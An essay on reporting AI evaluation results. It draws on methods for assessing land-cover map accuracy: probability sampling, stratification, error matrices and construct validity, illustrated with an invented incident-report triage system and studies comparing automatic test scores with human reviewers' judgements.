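# Reporting AI evaluation results: lessons from the accuracy assessment of land-cover maps

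## How land-cover maps are checked, and why AI evaluations face the same problem

Accuracy assessment is the part of remote sensing (the study of the Earth from satellites and aircraft) that measures how often a map is right. Map-makers check the map against better information at a sample of places, then estimate how much of the whole map is wrong. Evaluators of AI systems do much the same when they run a system on a set of test cases and report the share it got right. In both fields, a high score can be correct and still mislead the people who rely on it. Map-makers have been working on that problem for about fifty years.

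### What a land-cover map is

A land-cover map shows what physically covers the ground, such as trees, crops, buildings, bare rock or water. It is made from satellite images, in which each pixel represents a square of ground, between 10 and 500 metres a side in most current global maps. The map-maker trains a classification algorithm on locations whose class is already known, then uses it to assign a class to every pixel in the region. Climate modellers use these maps, as do governments that have to report how much forest they have lost. *Key Issues in Rigorous Accuracy Assessment of Land Cover Products*, a 2019 review by Stehman and Foody, calls making such a map with standard software "trivially easy".

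Olofsson, Foody and colleagues (2014), in *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change*, assume that any map made from satellite data contains some error. Some of it comes from dividing land into classes. Woodland thins out into grass with no clear line between them, yet the mapmaker has to put each pixel in one class. A single pixel can also cover several kinds of land. Stehman (2020), in *Ground Verification and Accuracy Assessment*, gives the example of one that contains a paved road running between planted fields. More error comes from the imagery, the algorithm and the analyst's biases. Stehman and Foody point out that different training examples, algorithms or images can produce very different maps of the same region, and that published global maps typically disagree about the class of much of the land they cover. They write that each map is "nothing more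 than a pretty picture" until someone supplies outside evidence, which is the only way to settle which map to believe.

### Checking the map at a sample of places

Nobody can check every pixel on a land-cover map. Stehman describes four steps for assessing accuracy: select a sample of pixels, find out what is really there, compare that with the class on the map, and estimate accuracy from the comparisons. Pixels used to train the algorithm should not be used to test it, because the accuracy estimate usually comes out too high. The sample can be a tiny fraction of the map, since precision depends on the number of pixels checked and hardly at all on the percentage of the region they cover.

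*Design and Analysis for Thematic Map Accuracy Assessment* (Stehman and Czaplewski, 1998) divided an assessment into three parts, and the field has used that division ever since.

The sampling design is the set of rules for choosing which places to check from the population, which here means every pixel in the mapped region. Good practice is to use a probability sample, in which pixels are chosen at random and each has a known, nonzero chance of selection. If a surveyor checks only the places she can reach by road, the rest of the region has no chance of selection, and her results apply only to land near roads. The chances need not be equal. She may divide the region into groups, or strata, and sample a small but important stratum more heavily, provided that her formulas account for the unequal chances.

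The response design is the set of rules for deciding the right answer at each sampled place, called the reference label, and whether the map agrees with it. The reference label can come from a field visit, an aerial photograph or a drone. For a map of land-cover change since 1990, nobody can go back to see the land as it was, and the satellite images used to make the map may be the only record. An expert then studies each sampled pixel more carefully than anyone could study the whole region. The expert should not know which class the map shows. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025) avoids the common phrase "ground truth" for these labels because even field surveys contain mistakes.

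The analysis summarizes the comparisons mainly in an error matrix, which is a table of map classes against reference labels. Correct pixels fall on the diagonal, and each kind of mistake has its own cell. Overall accuracy is the share of the area on the diagonal. User's accuracy and producer's accuracy each describe a single class. For forest, user's accuracy is the share of land mapped as forest that really is forest, and producer's accuracy is the share of real forest that is mapped as forest.

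Good work in one part cannot make up for bad work in another. If all the sample sites are near roads, even perfect labels only show how accurate the map is near roads. Careless labels give a precise but wrong estimate of the map's accuracy, even when the sample is well drawn.

### How a map can be 95% accurate and useless

Overall accuracy is perhaps the figure that map-makers report most often, and it can be high even when a map fails completely. In a minimal example from Tyukavina and colleagues, a map has two classes, "change" and "no change", and 5% of the land has changed. If the map shows no change anywhere, it is still 95% accurate.

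The blank map can even score higher than a map that finds some of the change. In a region of 1,000 square kilometres where 50 have changed, the blank map classifies 950 correctly, so its overall accuracy is 95%. A second map might find 40 of the 50 changed square kilometres and wrongly mark another 60 as changed. It would classify 40 changed and 890 unchanged square kilometres correctly, for an overall accuracy of 93%, though anyone looking for illegal logging would want the second map. The blank map scores higher because change has a low prevalence, meaning that its true share of the population is small. When a class is rare, overall accuracy depends almost entirely on the common class.

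Real maps show the same effect in a milder form. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a comparison of several global maps of surface water, in which every map had an overall accuracy between 98% and 100%. At the places where errors were likely, mainly shorelines, lakes and river banks, accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%. The overall figures made the maps look almost interchangeable because most of a continent is plainly dry land, which is easy to classify correctly.

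### Fifty years of practice

Accuracy assessment goes back to about 1975. In an early paper from that year, which Stehman and Foody found in their search of the journal *Remote Sensing of Environment*, people with no experience of radar images tried to identify the land cover of 32 objects in Melbourne, Florida, and the result was just the proportion they got right. Other early assessors already used error matrices and stratified samples. They also left out margins of error and described their samples too vaguely for anyone to repeat the selection, and both habits persist.

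Congalton (1991), in *A Review of Assessing the Accuracy of Classifications of Remotely Sensed Data*, collected the scattered methods and based all the analysis on the error matrix. Stehman and Czaplewski added the three-part structure in 1998, noting that the method was widely accepted although nobody had fully described its basic structure. In 2014, Olofsson and colleagues published eight recommendations for maps of change. They called these "good practice" rather than "best practice" because no single procedure suits every map, and they asked authors to document any departure that could substantially affect the results.

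Stehman and Foody then set out six principles for judging an assessment:

- Map relevant: the figures reflect the real make-up of the region. If 3 to 5% of the land has changed and the error matrix shows change on half of it, the assessment describes some other place.
- Statistically rigorous: the assessor draws a probability sample, uses formulas that fit the way she drew it, and reports standard errors or confidence intervals.
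- Quality assured: someone checks the reference labels, for instance by having two interpreters label the same places independently and without seeing the map.
- Reliable: a different sample and different interpreters with the same training would produce roughly the same figures.
- Transparent: the assessors disclose what went wrong, such as places that they could not reach or that lay under cloud.
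- Reproducible: the documentation is full enough for someone else to repeat the work, ideally with the code and the sample data.

They present these six as ideals that a project meets to a degree. None requires the map to be accurate. They think a poor map with a rigorous assessment can be very useful, because its users know where it fails.

The current guidelines for the method are in a 2025 protocol by Tyukavina and colleagues, which replaces guidelines from 2006 and includes tables of what an assessment should report. The Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), through which the world's space agencies coordinate their work, has endorsed it. The protocol describes a map without an accuracy assessment as "just a prototype or an untested hypothesis" that nobody should use as a source of information. It also states that at least 30% of a mapping project's budget should go to the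 assessment.

Land-cover mapping has a mature method for checking accuracy, but people don't always follow it. Stehman and Foody cite a survey of 209 articles on one type of map assessment, of which only a third explained how the sample was selected. Tyukavina and colleagues complain that many global maps are still published without independent, rigorous validation, and that AI now lets people produce such maps faster than anyone checks them. But the field has an agreed standard, so a reviewer can say exactly what is missing. AI evaluation does not have one yet. In March 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, was still collecting comments on a draft guide to automated testing of language models, and in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* it wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

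### An AI evaluation in the same terms

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation as a test that gives an AI system an input and applies grading logic to its output. Each test case is called an item. The grader can be code (such as a suite of software tests), another AI model working from written criteria, or a person. The grades are combined into a score, which someone uses to make a decision, such as whether to deploy the system. Most of these elements have a counterpart in map validation.

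| | Land-cover map | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Every pixel in the mapped region | Every case that the reported score is supposed to cover |
| Unit of the test | A sampled pixel | An item |
| What the assessor checks | The class on the map | The system's output |
| Reference label | The class that a surveyor or interpreter assigns | An answer key or an expert's verdict |
| Response design | Rules for labelling a pixel and judging agreement | Rules for fixing the right answer and marking the output against it |
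| Analysis | Error matrix and accuracy figures | Score, sometimes with an error matrix |
| Decision | Where to send forest rangers, for example | Whether to deploy the system, for example |

The same arithmetic as in the 5% example applies to AI evaluations. Suppose a company uses an AI system to read 1,000 incident reports, 50 of which describe something serious. A system that marks every report "not serious" is right 95% of the time.

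AI evaluations can also go wrong because graders differ in what they can mark. Code is fast and cheap to run and returns the same verdict every time, so it suits checkable quantities, meaning results that a cheap, agreed procedure can mark right or wrong. In Anthropic's example, when an agent reports that a flight is booked, the grader can check the database for the reservation. But much of what people want from an AI system calls for inferential judgements, which are conclusions that go beyond what anyone can directly observe, such as whether an incident is serious or whether a piece of code is fit to use. Anthropic notes that, in research, experts may disagree on whether a summary of the evidence is comprehensive, and a market scan and a scientific report have to meet different standards.

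Suppose the system also copies the date and site from each incident report, and an automatic check shows that it is right 98% of the time. A manager who reads "98% accurate" may let the system choose which incidents to investigate, even though the figure covers only dates and sites. Anyone who looked at the blank map's error matrix would have seen the failure, because the test included the missing class. Here nobody tested the system's judgement, so reanalysing the results can't show how good it is.

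Evaluators know about this danger. It falls under construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing it is supposed to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, discusses it in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers. The network warns that automating grading creates pressure to measure what a machine can score rather than what the evaluator wants to know. It recommends checking automatic marks against human judgements on a representative sample. The guide does not cover the interpretation of results, which is where the manager went wrong.

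Evaluators therefore need a way to keep readers from mistaking a score on checkable quantities for a score on inferential judgements. If they borrow the methods of map validation, they need to test each step, because the two fields differ in ways that could make the methods fail. A map-maker can list every pixel, but nobody has a list of the requests that people will send to an AI system next year. A finished map gives a pixel the same label every time, while an AI system may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. A surveyor who doubts a label can sometimes visit the site and look at the trees, but an evaluator has no equivalent way to find out whether an incident was serious.

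## Separating what can be checked from what has to be inferred

An evaluator's first step is to list every claim that readers will use the report to support and mark each one as checked or inferred. A checked claim reports a quantity that can be checked, such as the share of dates that a system copied correctly. An inferred claim depends on a judgement, such as whether an incident is serious. An inferred claim can be well supported, but only by evidence about the judgement itself.

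It helps to write the list before running an AI evaluation, just as Tyukavina and colleagues want map-makers to plan the accuracy assessment before they start on the map. An evaluator who notices early that no item tests a claim can write more items or drop the claim. If she notices only after the results are in, she may be tempted to support the claim with a score that doesn't test it.

### Tree cover and deforestation

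A land-cover map shows what is on the ground, such as trees or bare soil, but not land use, which is what people do with the land. If last year's satellite image shows trees and this year's shows bare soil, an interpreter can be confident that the trees have gone. She can't tell from the images whether this is deforestation, because that depends on what somebody intends to do next. The clearing is ordinary forestry if a timber company felled the trees and plans to replant, but deforestation if a farmer plans to grow soya there.

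An accurate map of tree cover loss can therefore lead to a badly wrong statement about deforestation. Suppose a map correctly shows 100 square kilometres of loss, but timber companies will replant 60 of them. A newspaper that reports 100 square kilometres of deforestation has overstated it by a factor of 2.5. An accuracy assessment would not catch this error, because every pixel of the map is right. The newspaper's mistake was to treat all tree cover loss as deforestation.

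The interpreter could settle the question by looking up the felling permit, visiting the site, or waiting a few years to see whether seedlings appear. So a claim about land use is inferred when the only evidence is two satellite images, but may become checkable when there is a public register of felling permits. Similarly, only someone who can see the booking database can check an agent's claim to have booked a flight. Evaluators should mark each claim as checkable or inferred according to the evidence they have.

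But the comparison with land use has a limit. Anyone who waits long enough will usually find out what happened to a clearing, whereas two competent safety officers can know everything about an incident and still disagree about whether it was serious.

### The claims behind one accuracy figure

The remaining steps use a larger version of the invented incident-report example. The company now collects 10,000 reports a year, and the AI system extracts several fields from each one, including the equipment involved and the number of people hurt. It then decides whether to escalate the report to the safety team for investigation, and it marks 500 reports for escalation. Staff compare the extracted fields with the original documents and find that 98% are correct. The company's draft evaluation report opens with "The system is 98% accurate."

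Managers will use that sentence to support several different claims:

| Claim | Checked or inferred | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The system extracts 98% of fields correctly | Checked | Comparison with the original documents |
| It marked 500 of the 10,000 reports | Checked | A count |
| The 500 reports deserve an investigation | Inferred | Safety officers' verdicts on those reports |
| The other 9,500 can safely go without one | Inferred | Safety officers' verdicts on a sample of those reports |
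| The system names the likely cause of an incident correctly | Inferred | Findings from full investigations |
| The safety team can stop reading reports itself | Inferred | All of the above, and a decision about which mistakes the company can tolerate |

The company has evidence for only the first two rows. The fourth is the claim most likely to get someone hurt, and it is also the easiest to leave off the list, because nobody writes it down. The company makes it implicitly by deciding to investigate only what the system escalates.

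Even if the system also reports how confident it is in each escalation, an inferred claim is still unchecked. Map-making algorithms produce similar figures for their own uncertainty, but Tyukavina and colleagues do not accept them as an accuracy assessment, which has to compare the map with independent evidence.

Few developers of AI tests seem to write such a list. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test items) in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found technical and conceptual shortcomings across them. Their recommendations include mapping out what can and cannot be measured.

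### Construct validity

The gap between tree cover loss and deforestation resembles the problem of construct validity in AI evaluation. The term comes from psychological testing, where a construct is something that a test is designed to measure but nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. Since a tester can't compare a score with a person's true intelligence, she has to work out what else should be true if the score measures intelligence, and then check whether it is.

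The company could do the same for escalation. If the system can recognise serious incidents, experienced safety officers who read the same reports should mostly agree with it. The incidents it escalates should lead to more repairs and more injury claims than the ones it doesn't escalate. Its decision should stay the same when someone rewrites a report in clumsier English or pads it with routine detail. If any of these predictions failed, that would be evidence against the system's ability to recognise serious incidents. The 98% for extracted fields doesn't test any of them.

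Even when every number is checkable, the choice of number can change the conclusion. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines "research taste" in AI systems as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark covers the experimental part. A model receives a fixed research problem and designs a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carries out. A model that reaches the same score as a human expert with half the computing counts as having twice the taste. On this measure, the best models' taste has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025. When Sherburn measured final performance instead, the doubling time was 14.6 months, with no sign of a speed-up. Both figures can be correct, so anyone who reports that AI's research taste doubles every three months needs to argue that saving computing is the right way to measure taste.

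### Why accurate facts do not make accurate judgements

The following calculation shows how a system with 98% of its facts right can still go far wrong in its conclusions. It uses the likely cause of each incident as the example, because the arithmetic is easiest to follow for a judgement with many possible answers.

Several fields may bear on the cause, and one wrong field can be enough to mislead the system. Suppose that all the relevant facts are right in 97% of reports. When they are right, the system names the correct cause 70% of the time. When at least one is wrong, it still gets the cause right 20% of the time. The share of causes it gets right is then:

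0.97 × 0.70 + 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.679 + 0.006 = 0.685

The system's accuracy on causes is 68.5%, nearly 30 percentage points below its accuracy on facts. In 10,000 reports, it would name the wrong cause 3,150 times. Only 240 of those mistakes would come from reports with a wrong fact. The other 2,910 would be wrong conclusions drawn from correct facts.

By the same calculation, a 10-point improvement in inferring the cause from correct facts would help more than removing every error in the facts. With no errors in the facts, the system would name the right cause 70% of the time, a gain of 1.5 points. If engineers left the facts alone and raised the system's accuracy when the facts are right from 70% to 80%, the overall figure would rise to 78.2%, a gain of 9.7 points.

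Let *f* be the share of cases with the right facts, *a* the accuracy of the judgement when the facts are right, and *b* its accuracy when they are wrong. The overall accuracy of the judgement is *fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*. If *f* is 97%, *b* can change the result by at most 3 percentage points, so the result depends almost entirely on *a*. Checking the facts doesn't measure *a*, and if *a* and *b* are unknown, the overall accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

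The same applies to escalation. A system could score 100% for extracted fields by copying every one perfectly, and then escalate the 500 longest reports.

### Code that passes its tests

The two kinds of accuracy may still be correlated in practice, and experiments can test whether they are. Software is well suited to such experiments because an automatic grader and a person can both assess the same piece of code.

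In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a small trial in a *Research Update*. The researchers gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year. Each task came with tests that the original human programmer had written. The agent's code passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 19 points. The researchers then read 15 of the agent's attempts and found none that the project could accept without substantial extra work.

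Four of the 15 passed the tests. Of these, one still got the core of the task wrong, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make such code acceptable, about a third of the time the original programmers spent on the whole task. The trial was very small, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects themselves. Both projects are mature and require tidier code than many others.

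The organisation followed this up in March 2026 with a larger and better study. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, from the well-known projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written to resolve 95 reported issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change. They judged each one much as they would in their normal work, and either accepted it or asked for revisions.

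Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so some of their rejections might reflect the reviewer's mood or taste more than the code. To measure this, the researchers mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted a model's work on 34% of issues, its adjusted score was 50%. This raises the models' scores, and a model can reach 100% by matching the acceptance rate of the human-written changes.

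After adjustment for maintainers' own inconsistency, their acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the rates at which the models passed the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. By the adjusted figures, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions, while others were because the code did not fix the issue or broke something else.

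The standard error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 changes. The true figure could plausibly be as low as 55%. Even then, a rough calculation from the published averages gives a gap of about 16 points.

The researchers also found what they call weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year. When they kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

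The researchers qualify their main result. They studied part of one benchmark with one agent setup. The maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human-written changes. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would read the reviewer's comments and try again. Better instructions might well have fixed many of the problems, so the study does not show that the models could not write acceptable code.

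It also describes old models. The newest of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. The benchmark is out of date too. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that the company dropped it because of flawed tests and because its contents had leaked into training data. Subtracting 24 points from a current model's test score would therefore not give a sound estimate. Later studies can still use the design, in which people and an automatic grader mark the same work and the researchers measure how far people disagree with past decisions.

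The evidence for newer models is looser. The research institute Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). After a further round with newer models, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the institute's standard for an employee, although two of them led its index of general capabilities. The index and the staff grades covered different work, so some of the gap between them may come from the tasks rather than the grading.

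### Research with and without a score

Code can be checked by running it, but a research proposal can't be checked until someone has spent months on the work. People must decide long before then whether it is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make that decision in AI safety research by showing each model two proposals and asking it to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred.

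Experienced researchers' preferences were hard to establish. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in the field, to score 135 proposals written by an AI model. At first, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, after the discussion, had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in these pairs an estimated 77% of the time.

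The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferred answer 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so even this score is only narrowly better than guessing. Nearly all the other models scored within the range that guessing would produce. Baig and colleagues point out that two of these, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Inferring their research judgement from those tests would have been badly wrong, at least for judgement of this kind.

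The result is limited because the answer key records what one of ten people preferred, and nobody knows which proposals would have produced good research. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that they or the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. The models also gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its research question, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

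Other work at Anthropic shows that AI can perform very differently in the same field when it has a score to aim for. Researchers there asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception, each measurable by a benchmark. The agents' best method against deception did better than ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and held up in a separate audit of the model's behaviour in longer conversations.

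AI agents did better than experienced people at fixing failures that a benchmark could measure, but AI models did worse than experienced people at choosing between proposals. An agent working on a measurable failure can try an idea and look at the score, while a model choosing between proposals gets no such feedback. This may explain part of the difference, but the tasks and the models also differed in other ways. A report on the agents' success should not claim that AI can now do safety research in general. frmsaul (2026) notes in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that someone still has to decide which numbers are worth improving.

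Designing a good experiment takes judgement, and in Sherburn's test the best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The results above therefore don't mean that AI is bad at judgement. Sherburn could test this judgement because its consequences can be measured. But he had to fix the research problem in advance, so the test left out the choice of what to work on, which is closer to what Baig and colleagues were asking about. Evaluators who find a checkable consequence of a judgement should use it and record which part of the judgement it leaves out.

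### When a checkable score can stand in for a judgement

People who rely on automatic scores can reasonably reply that expert graders are slow and expensive, and that they disagree with one another. Systems that do better on one task also tend to do better on most others, so a checkable score may track the judged quality well enough to be useful.

For code, the test score is a rough upper limit on how much maintainers would accept. In the March 2026 study, maintainers also reviewed AI-written changes that had failed the automatic tests. Across 27 issues, they found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change, so failing the tests is strong evidence that code is not acceptable. Code has to work to be acceptable, but a system can misread a field, such as the date of a fire, and still be right to send the report to the safety team. The company's 98% therefore isn't even an upper limit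 on correct escalations.

A checkable score can also rank systems correctly while overstating how good they all are. Suppose that system A passes the tests on 80% of tasks and maintainers accept its work on 50%, while system B passes on 70% and they accept 40%. The test results are enough for choosing between A and B, but someone deciding whether to accept A's code without review needs the 50% figure. Epoch AI's results partly fit this pattern. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch's capabilities index and was one of the two best models on the institute's work tasks, but it still fell well short of what Epoch expects from staff.

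Models may not even rank in the same order on tests as in maintainers' reviews. In the March 2026 study, Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 issues, GPT-5 on 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. Despite these similar scores, the maintainers' reviews showed GPT-5 to be substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality. The relation between the two kinds of score may also change over time. Developers train models on tasks that a computer can grade, and METR warned in 2025 that raising such scores might not bring matching gains in real work. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching a student to the test.

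An evaluator can test whether a checkable score works as a substitute for expert grading by grading the same outputs both ways. The outputs should come from several systems, including recent ones, and the experts should not know which system produced an output or how the automatic grader marked it. Including some human work of known quality, as the 2026 researchers did, will show how much the experts vary. If both methods put the systems in the same order, and their scores differ by about the same amount for each system, she has evidence that the checkable score can rank similar systems on similar work. If that difference varies from one system to another by more than the margins of error, she should not use the score even for ranking.

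Two unrelated scores would rank three systems in the same order by chance one time in six, and five systems one time in 120. Even with five, systems with close scores may swap places if someone repeats the test.

The company could also check whether a single system makes better escalation decisions on reports where it got every field right. If the decisions are no better, field accuracy is a poor guide to which ones to trust. This is worth checking because, in the 2025 trial, poor documentation and untidy formatting were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed, though with only 15 attempts the comparison is rough.

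None of this lets an evaluator infer the quality of the system's judgements from a checkable score. To show that quality, she has to report how often the experts approved of the judgements, on a sample that represents the cases readers care about. Until the company has such a sample, its report should open with something like "The system extracted 98% of fields correctly. We have not tested whether it escalates the right reports."

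## Choosing the cases to test

The company still needs safety officers' verdicts on a sample of its incident reports. Suppose the officers have time to read 400 of the year's 10,000. How the company picks those 400 will limit what it can claim afterwards, however carefully the officers read them.

### The population and the list

The company wants a figure that covers all 10,000 reports, so those are its population. It also needs a sampling frame, the list or boundary from which the evaluator draws the sample. The frame may not match the population. If some sites file reports on paper and the database leaves them out, a sample drawn from the database can't include them. The evaluator can add the paper reports to the database or restrict her claim to electronic ones. Tyukavina and colleagues allow map-makers to restrict their claims in this way when reference data cover only part of a region,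 but consider it less satisfactory.

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one case. A fire may produce six reports from six witnesses. The unit is the report if readers want to know how many reports the system handles correctly, and the incident if they want to know how many incidents it misses. When the unit is the incident, overlooking all six reports counts as one miss. Map-makers sometimes get this wrong when they sample blocks of pixels to save money and then compare whole blocks with the map, because the result describes a coarser map than the one users receive.

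### Why random selection supports a claim

In a probability sample, the assessor knows each sampled unit's chance of selection, so she can use the sample to estimate accuracy across the whole population. A report with a 1 in 50 chance of selection represents 50 reports. If she repeated the draw many times, her estimates of overall accuracy would average out at the true figure, and their spread would show how far off a single estimate is likely to be. The usual measure of that spread is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. This approach, called design-based inference, needs no assumptions about which reports are difficult or where the system makes mistakes.

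Without random selection, a large sample can be worse than a small one, because it makes a wrong figure look precise. Suppose the system handles 10,000 reports a year and decides wrongly on 3% of them, and staff complain about half of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones. Each year they complain about 150 wrong decisions and 194 right ones. An evaluator who grades only those cases finds an error rate of 44%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. After ten years she has 3,440 cases and a margin of less than 2 points, but she still estimates the error rate at 44% instead of 3%.

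Evaluators often collect cases this way. Zhang et al. (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, note that real interactions tend to reach a human grader through a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention. They found that the bias in such a sample persisted as the sample grew, and that the 95% intervals contained the true figure much less than 95% of the time. Evaluators can't tell from the labels alone whether they have corrected properly for the selection. Zhang et al. therefore recommend probability samples, which are easy to draw from a benchmark because the evaluator decides which items to run.

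An assessor can also spoil a random sample after drawing it. If the officers swap reports that are too vague to judge for clearer ones, vague reports no longer have their proper chance of selection, and the system will probably look better than it is. Stehman and Foody suggest publishing the original sample before anyone collects reference labels, so that outsiders can see whether the assessors moved or dropped anything.

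### Three ways to draw the sample

In simple random sampling, every possible set of 400 reports has the same chance of selection. The evaluator numbers the reports and has a computer pick 400 at random. In systematic sampling, a similar method, she starts at a random place in the list and takes every 25th report. This spreads the sample evenly over the year, but the sample can be unrepresentative if the list has a repeating pattern that matches the interval.

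In stratified sampling, she draws a separate random sample from each stratum. In cluster sampling, she draws groups of cases, such as ten of the company's sites, and then reads all the reports from those sites or a random selection. Reports from the same site tend to resemble each other, so 400 reports from ten sites usually give a less precise estimate than 400 from the whole company.

Stehman and Foody's advice is to "stratify for objectives, cluster for costs". The assessors of the US national land-cover map for 1992 used clusters because they had to buy paper aerial photographs, and one photograph covered many pixels. They stopped using clusters in later editions, once they could view free imagery online. The company has no reason to use clusters either, since its officers read reports on a screen. But it does have a reason to stratify, because the system marked only 500 of the 10,000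 reports for escalation. A simple random sample of 400 would contain about 20 of those, too few to show whether the system's escalations are correct.

The company therefore treats the marked and unmarked reports as two strata and draws 200 from each. The selection probability is 200/500, or 0.4, for a marked report and 200/9,500, or about 0.021, for an unmarked one. Each marked report in the sample therefore represents 2.5 reports, and each unmarked one represents 47.5.

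A sample does not have to contain each class in the same proportion as the population. Stehman and Foody call the common belief that it does a myth. Marked reports make up half of the company's sample but only 5% of the population, and the estimates will still be sound if the company weights them.

### Estimating accuracy from a stratified sample

To estimate overall accuracy, the evaluator multiplies the accuracy in each stratum by that stratum's share of the population and adds the results. With *W* for a stratum's share, *p* for the accuracy in its sample and *n* for the number of cases in that sample, the estimate is:

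accuracy = *W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂ + …

and its standard error is:

√[ *W*₁²*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/(*n*₁ − 1) + *W*₂²*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/(*n*₂ − 1) + … ]

Before it has results, the company can put guesses into these formulas to plan the sample. Suppose the system is right about 80% of the reports it marked and 98% of those it left unmarked. Overall accuracy would then be 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.98, or 97.1%. An evaluator who forgot the weights and just counted correct decisions in the sample would get 89%.

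The same guesses show what the company gains and loses with different ways of splitting 400 reports:

| Reports sampled | Standard error, overall accuracy | Standard error, marked reports | Standard error, unmarked reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random: about 20 marked, 380 unmarked | 0.84 points | 8.9 points | 0.72 points |
| Equal split: 200 marked, 200 unmarked | 0.95 points | 2.8 points | 0.99 points |
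| Best split for overall accuracy: 52 marked, 348 unmarked | 0.77 points | 5.5 points | 0.75 points |

The equal split makes the estimate for marked reports about three times as precise and the estimate of overall accuracy slightly less precise. This suits a company that wants to know whether its escalations are justified. The third row uses Neyman allocation, which samples each stratum in proportion to its size multiplied by √(*p*(1 − *p*)). It gives the smallest standard error for one chosen figure, so the evaluator first has to know which figure matters most.

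For a single stratum, or for a simple random sample, the number of cases she needs is:

*n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

Here *p* is the accuracy she expects, *d* is the margin of error she can accept, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval. With an expected accuracy of 80% and a margin of 5 points, she needs 246 cases. If she doesn't know what accuracy to expect, she can use 50%, which gives the largest sample size, 384. The company's 200 marked reports give a margin of about 5.5 points, while 20 reports would have given a margin of more than 17 points.

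These formulas leave out a correction for the share of the population sampled. Map-makers can ignore it because they sample hundreds of pixels out of millions, but the company is reading 200 of only 500 marked reports. For a claim about those 500, the correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 − 200/500), or 0.77, and the margin falls to 4.3 points. The company should not apply the correction to a claim about how the system will treat future reports, since it has read none of those.

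Tyukavina and colleagues endorse an old rule of thumb that each stratum should have at least 50 cases. They also warn against concluding much from a sample without errors. If an assessor checks 100 randomly chosen cases and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.3%. At that rate, the company's 9,500 unmarked reports would include almost 220 serious incidents that nobody investigates.

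### Why hard cases need a stratum of their own

Splitting the sample equally between marked and unmarked reports captures fewer of the serious incidents that the system missed. If the guesses above are right, 2% of the unmarked reports, or 190, describe such incidents. A simple random sample of 400 would contain seven or eight of them, but the equal split would contain only about four because it includes fewer unmarked reports.

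Lamarche, Santoro and colleagues (2017), in *Compilation and Validation of SAR and Optical Data Products*, faced this problem with maps of the world's lakes and rivers. In their comparison, described earlier, every map scored at least 98% overall but no more than 89% where errors were likely. Water covers so little of the land that a random sample consists almost entirely of dry ground. The standard remedy is to sample mapped water and mapped land as separate strata. This provides plenty of places where the map shows water, but any water the map missed lies in the huge land stratum, where the sample will rarely include it.

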